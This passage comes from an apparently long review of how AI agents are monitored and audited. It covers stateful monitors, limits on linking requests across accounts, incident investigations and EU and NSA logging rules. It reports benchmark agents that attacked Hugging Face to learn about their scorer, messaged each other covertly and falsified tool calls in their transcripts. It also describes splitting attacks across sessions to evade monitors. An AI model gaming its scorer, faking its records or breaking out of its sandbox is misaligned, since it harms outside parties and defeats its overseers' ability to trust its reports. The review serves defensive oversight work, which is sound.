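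Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first alert, counting it as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carried out the goal. On the tasks spread over several instructions, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of harmful runs at some point, but their first alert was timely in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the other first alerts came before the first harmful commitment. Some of these early alerts would still be useful. Of 21 the group examined, 18 pointed to preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email, and only one was plainly baseless.

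Those detection rates are for a monitor that may flag up to 10% of harmless runs, or 100,000 a day in the example above. With a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and task type with Gemma 4 were unusable, because they gave the highest possible suspicion score to more than 2% of harmless runs. An investigator could use such scores to decide which runs to read first, but a provider could not refuse requests based on them.

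Reading the history also takes more compute. In a 30-message run, a monitor that rereads the history after every new message processes 465 messages instead of 30, although checking only the agent's actions reduces this number.

If Ana's agent gives the upload to a subagent, the monitor needs both transcripts. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the agent that delegates the work, because its transcript contains every instruction it sent. A company that runs all the agents can also combine their transcripts in chronological order. If another company runs the subagent, the monitor gets only the messages between the two agents.

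### Comparing accounts as requests arrive

A monitor that keeps one history per user can't detect a task spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a later study by some of the same researchers, groups requests by their content instead. For each new request, the monitor works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
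2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of earlier requests and finds the closest, $j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$. If even that one is too far away, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The monitor stores the request and its score with the cluster and leaves out duplicates.
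5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. All other requests go through.

The monitor adds up a cluster's $k$ highest suspicion scores and triggers a review if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the threshold is 2.5. Five related requests that each score 0.55 add up to 2.75 and trigger a review, although none would have looked alarming alone. Each of the $k$ requests must also exceed a minimum score, so a large cluster of innocent requests doesn't trigger a review.

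Clustering makes the search fast enough for live traffic. If a million earlier transcripts fall into 5,000 clusters, the monitor makes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Only a small share of requests reaches the language model in step 5, and the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic that mixed attacks on cybersecurity exercises with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, mainly coding and web tasks. Each attack spanned several agent conversations. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. The standard monitor used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

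| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor could detect 85% of attacks while refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard monitor. It also detected attacks about 30% earlier, with attackers completing 25.4 harmful steps before detection at the 99th percentile, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. This measure counts missed attacks at their full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than detecting them sooner.

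Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures above don't show this clearly, because the comparisons at the two traffic levels use different false-alarm rates. Real traffic would be harder still to monitor. With ten harmful runs in a million, there are about 100,000 harmless runs for each harmful one, a thousand times as many as in the hardest simulation. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 14,700 harmless runs a day. The results are good evidence that comparing accounts helps, but at these settings the monitor is better suited to choosing cases for review than to refusing requests automatically. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, so a current model might make fewer mistakes.

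Six testers who could inspect the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found two common grouping problems. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several nearby clusters instead of one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster too long and caused false alarms, so the group ranked the stored evidence by how suspicious it was. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), because the testers reused similar prompts under different accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Additional text from the same conversation stopped improving detection after a few thousand tokens.

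Grouping runs by similar content would help with only some of the support company's problems. Most of the company's runs concern customer records, so Ana's would probably share a cluster with hundreds of her colleagues' runs. That cluster could reveal a planted instruction that had affected several runs, but it wouldn't show which export belongs to which upload.

Instances have to share the clusters, just as they have to share the counts behind a rate limit. If eight instances each kept their own clusters, 16 related requests would be split into groups of about two, and perhaps no cluster would reach the threshold.

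### What requests alone can't show

Similar requests from different accounts may come from one person or from several people with similar jobs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service can't always tell which, even with a hypothetical monitor that has the full text of all current and past requests, knows exactly which ones the service can link through accounts, timing and other metadata, and has unlimited computing power. The proof also assumes that the monitor must allow or refuse each request before the service answers, that it doesn't know what happens to the answers afterwards, and that no single group of linked requests contains everything needed for the harmful task.

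Suppose two accounts that the tool server can't link each export half of a customer list. They may belong to two employees who each look after one region, or to one person collecting the whole list. The server receives the same requests at the same times in both cases, so any monitor that works from those requests must make the same decisions, although only the second case is harmful. Embeddings, suspicion scores and summaries don't help, because the monitor computes them from the same requests.

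Sun and colleagues describe this limit as a difference between state and evidence. A monitor that keeps state can preserve a signal about which requests belong together, but it can't create one. A longer log or a larger memory therefore doesn't remove the limit.

They also tested ten policies on 91 synthetic programming tasks. The policies were allowed to refuse at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same functions that the attacks needed, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. None reliably stopped the attacks within those limits. One policy, adapted from Brown and colleagues' design, blocked nothing at the setting chosen for the test.

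The two studies are compatible because they used different harmless traffic. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, most harmless conversations were about something other than the attack, so similarity was a useful clue. Sun and colleagues deliberately included legitimate requests for the same functions, which removes that clue. Exports and uploads are closer to the traffic in Sun and colleagues' study, since support staff make them all day for legitimate reasons.

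Stopping every attack can mean refusing many more legitimate requests when users have no stable identity. In one calculation, which assumed perfect knowledge of what each request provided, it meant refusing about 0.80% of comparable legitimate requests when these came from stable, recognisable groups, and 17.54% when each legitimate user's task appeared under a new identity. The lower figure holds only for a fixed attack with one attempt, and the advantage largely disappears if the attacker can try again. Sun and colleagues also had no data on how often people combine answers from unlinked accounts, so their proof establishes a limit but doesn't show how often it matters in practice.

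To overcome the limit, a service needs evidence from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reputation, payment information, credentials that protect privacy, reliable links between identities, and trustworthy records of outcomes or of who received the results. A service can also restrict what callers can combine by narrowing permissions, offering fewer tools or isolating environments. These measures make access harder for legitimate users, and linking identities also reduces their privacy.

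The support company can get much of this evidence with little effort by using tokens that name the employee and the run. Its monitor can then link two exports by the same person without inferring the connection from their content. A public tool server that accepts anonymous callers has no such identifiers.

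## How have investigators reconstructed agents' actions after real incidents?

After an incident, investigators have more time than a live monitor and can ask several companies for logs, but they can use only the records those companies kept. The fullest public account of such an investigation covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two cases from 2025 are useful comparisons. In one, attackers split their work across many agent sessions, and in the other, a Microsoft product left a file out of its audit log.

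### Seven hundred agents that looked like one

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to run ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the benchmark would score them.

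After an attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours, where people would usually have needed days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the real attack commands in the log, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. By July 16 the company had a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruders had touched, but it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

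The company's later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions and attributes them to "an autonomous AI agent". Hundreds of agents could easily have looked like one to Hugging Face, because the attackers shared stolen credentials and sent much of their traffic through one hijacked sandbox. The singular may also just be loose wording.

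OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but didn't know what the agents had done to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and it realized its own agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies connected their evidence by talking to each other. Trace context would hardly have helped, because intruders have no reason to send it.

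### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They published it four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI.

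| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the agents' activity | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later 285 | Unknown | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | Roughly 30% | Approximate times, and some messages traced to their writers |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% | The course of the large joint projects, and the discovery of falsified tool calls |

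Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The investigators also received a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most were file fragments, and about 63,000 were messages.

OpenAI picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. To check what this search missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writers of only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

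For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, collecting the ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a specific action and another six only to an agent. Matching messages to transcripts is a good test of whether the collection was complete, because the board and the transcripts recorded the same actions separately. The test can't reveal an agent that never posted, and some agents also exchanged files elsewhere.

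### Who wrote what, and when

Agents chose their own names on the board, such as PHASEONE10841, and nothing verified them. At first the investigators weren't sure that a name always referred to the same agent, and they mistook "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could match a message to the tool call that had written it instead of relying on the name.

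The agents had the same difficulty. On July 13 one of them admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Several then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

To find out how agents had influenced each other, the investigators used a model to pick out the most important messages each agent had written and read, then paired writers with readers. Ordinary tracing would have missed these links because the agents communicated through a shared store and sent no requests to each other.

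The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a server's reply, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in the stretches without any, where errors could reach hours. The estimates are good enough to put the stages of the attack in order, but not to show which of two agents acted first if their actions were a minute apart.

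### Motives

The investigators inferred motives by having a model label the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
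| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of their motives. Still, the gap between 97 and 21 is wide enough that a fair number of mistakes would not close it.

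An audit of tool calls alone could not have produced this table, because Hugging Face's log could show that someone had copied a dataset, but not that the agent was trying to learn how a benchmark worked.

### Gaps in the record

The most worrying problem for an auditor is that some transcripts were false. Agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, contain falsified tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but their first search for deception had missed the falsified calls entirely, and they accept that successful tampering might leave no evidence. A harness normally provides the best evidence of what an agent did, but only if the agent can't access the system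 that records its calls.

Other records had disappeared. When an agent's container reset, the latest part of its transcript was lost, which removed an estimated 3–4% of these agents' activity from the record. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but no longer remembered. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in Artifactory on July 4, and two days later OpenAI repaired it by switching to a clean copy, which erased the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. When OpenAI copied the later board on July 20, agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

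Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model overlooked data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change as routine diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied.

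The investigators could not query the internal model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, agreed on the seven questions with them and could redact anything that wasn't public. They state that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. They never learned why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

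OpenAI had some of the evidence before the attack, so better logs would not have solved everything. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says agents were already communicating through Artifactory in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a team at OpenAI saw models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation.

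### An espionage campaign in separate sessions

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which looks into real cases of misuse, investigated the second incident (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to Brown and colleagues, attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world. A program outside Anthropic's systems divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work and gave them to separate agent sessions. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from those sessions.

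Anthropic lacked the plan that connected the sessions, which was in the attackers' own program. Missing links between individual requests were probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code. An ID for each run would have correctly grouped the calls within each session, but it would not have shown that the sessions belonged to the same campaign.

Brown and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of splitting is enough to cause the difficulty. They had agents attempt hard cybersecurity exercises and kept the monitor and its instructions the same. The monitor caught practically every attack, at modest false-alarm rates, when the attacker broke up the task within one conversation, but only about 20% when the attacker spread it over separate conversations. The two attacks used different software to direct the agents, so the separation may not explain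 the whole difference.

The summary doesn't mention how Anthropic linked the real sessions. Anthropic may have used account details, payment records, network addresses, timing or the content of the requests. The method matters to other companies because an ordinary search by user might have found much of the campaign if the attackers reused accounts. If they didn't, Anthropic needed to compare sessions across accounts, which few tool servers could do.

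### A log entry without the file

The third case concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, and involved no swarm or attacker. Copilot's audit log is supposed to record which documents it uses. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the log showing that it had used the file. Korman describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

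Reports differ on what the log contained. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes file access with no log entry, while heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Copilot produced an empty one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that information was missing from the audit events for files stored in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document service. Most likely, the log recorded a conversation with Copilot but not the file. If so, an auditor would know that an employee had used Copilot, but not whether it had opened the payroll.

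Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, 44 days after Korman found it. It chose not to assign a CVE, the public number security teams use to track a flaw. Korman published the details after Microsoft said it would not notify customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. heise online reports that Microsoft had known about the problem for months.

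The missing entries are hard to reconstruct because the log looks the same whether Copilot never opened a file or opened it without recording the access. Unless another system logged the access, nobody can tell how many files were affected. Korman found the gap by having Copilot use a file and then looking for the entry. Any company can run the same check on its own agents for far less than the cost of an investigation.

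Load balancing is an unlikely cause, because the gap depended on how the user worded the request. If some servers had recorded files and others hadn't, the gap would have come and gone regardless of the wording.

### Comparing the causes

| Possible cause | OpenAI's agents | Espionage campaign | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless servers or load balancing | No evidence | Not shown | Unlikely |
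| Missing instrumentation | Yes: no times for actions, and activity lost in resets | Not shown | Yes |
| Shared identity | Yes on the message board, and probably in Hugging Face's logs | Not shown | No evidence |
| Deliberate splitting | Agents divided the work, but rarely to hide it from people | Yes | No |

In the first and second incidents, many agents shared the work, so no single transcript contains the whole operation. The espionage group split its operation so that each part would look harmless. OpenAI's agents mostly shared the work to get more done, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive humans.

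The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence against stateless infrastructure, because OpenAI had a transcript for nearly every agent that used the board, even though the sandboxes were short-lived. Some of the record was lost when containers were reset, because the log was not stored safely outside them. This would have happened with or without a load balancer.

The public record can't completely rule out load balancing as an obstacle either. Companies rarely publish how they route requests, and an engineer who spent two days merging logs from several servers might not think that worth reporting. To show that load balancing was the obstacle, an investigator would have to establish that records of the same run were on different instances and contained nothing that could be used to join them. Wijk and colleagues report no such problem, and neither does Hugging Face in its disclosure.

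## What records do laws and official guidance require, and what limits keeping them?

Security agencies now advise companies to keep records that link an agent's actions. From December 2027, the EU will require logs from some AI systems, although the law doesn't mention linking those logs. Privacy rules, contracts and costs give companies reasons to record less.

### What the security agencies ask for

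In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, its advice on using MCP safely. The NSA observes that many MCP programs keep no logs or record only minimal operational details. It recommends logging every tool call and model call with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It says the logs should capture "a traceable sequence of actions across sessions".

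The NSA (2026) released this advice on May 20, one day before MCP's maintainers settled the text of the revision that removed sessions. The guidance cites the November 2025 revision, but all of its logging recommendations still make sense under the new one.

| NSA's request | Without protocol sessions |
|---|---|
| Sequence of actions across sessions | Needs a run ID or trace ID from the harness |
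| Exact parameters | Unchanged |
| Identities involved | Available on every request if the server requires a login, but a shared account still hides the user |
| Hashes of results | Unchanged |
| Source information from HTTP headers | Headers now include the tool's name but no session ID |
| Detection of repeated requests | Harder, because a retry has a new request ID and a call that needs approval normally arrives twice |

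A session ID alone could not have met the first request, because it didn't link one session to the next. A company that wanted to follow all of the NSA's advice therefore already needed its own ID, so it loses less from the new revision than the wording suggests.

On April 30, the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber security agency and others in releasing broader advice on agents. That advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), describes several agents that together approve a payment by mistake. Each agent handles only part of the decision, and fragmented logs make it hard to find the one that went wrong. The agencies recommend unified audit logs for all interactions between agents and a separate cryptographic identity for each agent.

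The agencies also advise that agents should have no write access to logs and that a human should review any request to delete them. In another of their examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The falsified tool calls in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents suggest that the advice is sound.

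None of this guidance has the force of law, and someone still has to combine the logs. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work by role. Under its scheme, developers build the logging, and deployers configure and protect it. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to agents, has to keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

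In the support example, the company would be the sensible choice for this job because it runs the harness. But it can't make the operator of an outside tool server store the trace ID the server receives unless their contract requires it. The scheme also gives the job to the organisation most likely to be investigated.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the classification depends on what a system is for, not how it works. One high-risk group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A second group covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

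Ana's support agent would probably fall outside both groups. If the company started using it to rank job applicants, the agent could become high-risk, and the company could take on the duties of a provider (normally the developer) because it had changed the system's purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, though, that a system isn't high-risk just because it is used in a listed field such as hiring. Splitting the work among several agents probably wouldn't avoid the rules. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat agents that feed a decision-making system as part of one AI system.

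Three articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

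Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* show that other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the minimum period in the last two rows. The words "under its control" limit what a deployer must keep when its agent uses other companies' services. The deployer has to keep its harness's log, but it doesn't control an outside tool server's log, so the articles don't ensure that anyone keeps every part of a run.

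These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the first group, but an EU amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. The amended text on EUR-Lex sets December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second. A system on the market by its group's date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A hiring agent sold in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years, although most agents change so often that the exemption may not last long.

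### Would unlinked request logs be enough?

Suppose the company uses its agent to rank job applicants. Two recruiters start runs at the same time, and the tool server's instances log each call without identifying the run it came from.

These logs seem to meet the first paragraph of Article 12, because they are automatic records of events. The second paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 12*, sets a stricter requirement of "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. Logging must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The text doesn't mention sessions, runs or traces.

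The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The start and end of each use are the closest the article comes to requiring a session record. A provider of hiring software could argue that lawmakers knew how to require specific fields and chose not to for other systems.

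Commentators mostly agree on what the Act says but differ on how much it implies. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a session log for agents, whereas a voluntary standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, requires "session context". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reads the Act as prescribing outcomes rather than designs, but argues that auditing several agents requires joining their logs into a single trace. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) sees a difficulty for Article 12 itself because no single log captures the whole decision.

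*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) puts more weight on Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record. But if a record lacks the information a supervisor needs to decide a question, it can't show that effective oversight of that decision was possible. Bengio and colleagues go furthest, describing regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Regulation may be heading that way, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require either property.

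On the most plausible reading, unlinked logs meet the first paragraph but may fail the second, depending on what can go wrong. Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the agent mixed up two people's records. If the logs can't show which records the agent read before rejecting the applicant, they probably don't provide enough traceability for hiring. Unlinked logs might be adequate for a system that handles each request independently.

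More specific rules may settle this. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 12 and several other articles. A draft European standard, EN 18229-1, covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers need for monitoring, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither this standard nor the international one it refers to was final.

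According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, providers will also have to give deployers instructions for collecting, storing and interpreting the logs, and give authorities access to the logs on request. If a log only makes sense when sorted by run ID, the instructions should include that.

### Reasons to record less

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. A duty to log can justify a record that Ana's agent exported two customers' details, but it doesn't automatically justify a second copy of those details. Linking every call to Ana's name and a run ID creates another privacy problem, because the audit log then also records her working day minute by minute. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk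 AI system at work, but it doesn't limit what the log shows about them.

The NSA's request for exact parameters conflicts with other advice. AWS warns against logging personal information or credentials in agents' reasoning, and recommends removing personal information before storing anything. Once personal information is stored, every use of the log raises a data protection concern. If the hiring agent writes an applicant's medical details to storage that nobody can edit, the company can't remove them when the applicant asks. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google's warning that logs are a target for attackers, because they can contain sensitive parameters and users' inputs.

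#### What model providers keep

Contracts can remove a source of evidence. If an OpenAI customer with zero data retention loses its harness's log, OpenAI has no copy of the conversation to replace it. Customers of Anthropic's Managed Agents can permanently delete a session's log. An auditor who expects to use a provider's records therefore has to check which of the provider's products the customer uses and with what settings.

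A provider can store what it receives even if its API is stateless. Anthropic's Messages API is stateless by default, yet the company could study tool calls made through its public API. What a provider stores depends on the contract.

#### Identifiers that travel too far

If the harness puts `user.id=ana` in the baggage of each request, it reveals who set the task to every service that receives the baggage. This could include the file-sharing site, unless a gateway removes the field first. Copying tool arguments into headers can also expose them, because proxies may log headers even if they never store the body.

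A random trace ID reveals much less, but two services can still compare IDs to combine what they know about a run. The company could send each service a different random ID and keep a private list that matches the IDs to the run. Its auditor could then join the records, but the services would have no shared ID to compare. If the company lost the list, no one could use the IDs to join the records.

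#### Storage

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, much of them repetitive. Stateless model interfaces add to the repetition, because each request contains the conversation so far. Suppose a run makes 100 model calls and each adds 8 kilobytes to the conversation. A log of complete requests stores the first addition 100 times, the second 99 times, and so on:

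$$8 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 8 \times 5{,}050 = 40{,}400 \text{ kilobytes}$$

Storing every complete request takes about 40 megabytes for a conversation of 0.8 megabytes. At 10,000 runs a day, six months of complete requests take about 74 terabytes, while storing each addition once takes about 1.5. The agencies recommend "storage-efficient logging methods" without naming any, and storing each addition once is an obvious one. The log must also record every compaction or other change to the history, or an auditor can't rebuild what the model received.

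AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. A company that treated a high-risk agent's logs as operational logs would delete them well before the EU's six-month minimum.

### What each remedy preserves

Companies can reduce these risks and still keep some records. The table compares four methods by the questions an auditor needs to answer, assuming that each entry still has a run ID and a sequence number and that the log is tamper-evident.

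| Method | What did the agent do? | In what order? | For whom? | Can the auditor trust the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | Partly | Yes | Yes, if a consistent code replaces the name | Partly, since nobody can check what the filter removed |
| Hashes in place of content | The tool only, unless someone has the content | Yes | Yes, if the user ID stays readable | Yes, and it can verify content found elsewhere |
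| Content encrypted under separate keys | Yes, while the key exists | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the key exists; afterwards only for the readable fields |
| Short retention with legal hold | Yes, until deletion | Yes, until deletion | Yes, until deletion | Yes, until deletion |

Redaction is the easiest method to explain to a privacy officer, but it can destroy the most important evidence. If a filter removes email addresses from Ana's log, it may remove the address where the agent sent the customer data after following a planted instruction. Replacing each address with a consistent code is better, because an auditor could then see that five runs had used the same address, and an authorised person could look up the real one in a separate table.

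Hashes in the log can show whether the file that Ana's agent exported has the same contents as the one it uploaded. The two hashes will match even if the agent uploaded a copy with a new handle, but not if it changed a single character. However, hashing does little to keep short values private. Anyone who knows that the company has 10,000 customer numbers can hash them all in well under a second and find the one whose hash is in the log. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

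Encryption preserves the most information. If each run has its own key, an auditor can read one run without the others, and the company can destroy the key when it should no longer have the data. This makes the data unreadable without altering the stored entry, so the log's protection against tampering still works. However, keys for each run don't help much when one customer asks for deletion, because that customer's details may appear in hundreds of runs. The company would need separate keys for each customer's data, which is far more work.

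Short retention periods work only if someone notices a problem before the records are deleted. A legal hold suspends deletion of records that an investigation may need. The EU's AI Office can similarly order the operators it supervises to retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance, with fines if they don't. But a hold can't recover records that have already been deleted. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 30 days, a hold in mid-July would not have preserved any from May.

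To apply a hold, the company also has to identify the right records. If the logs have a run ID, it can preserve Ana's run and let the rest expire on schedule. Without a run ID, it may have to preserve every request from the period in question. If the company handles 10,000 runs a day and knows only the week in which the run took place, it would have to keep the personal data in 70,000 runs to investigate one.
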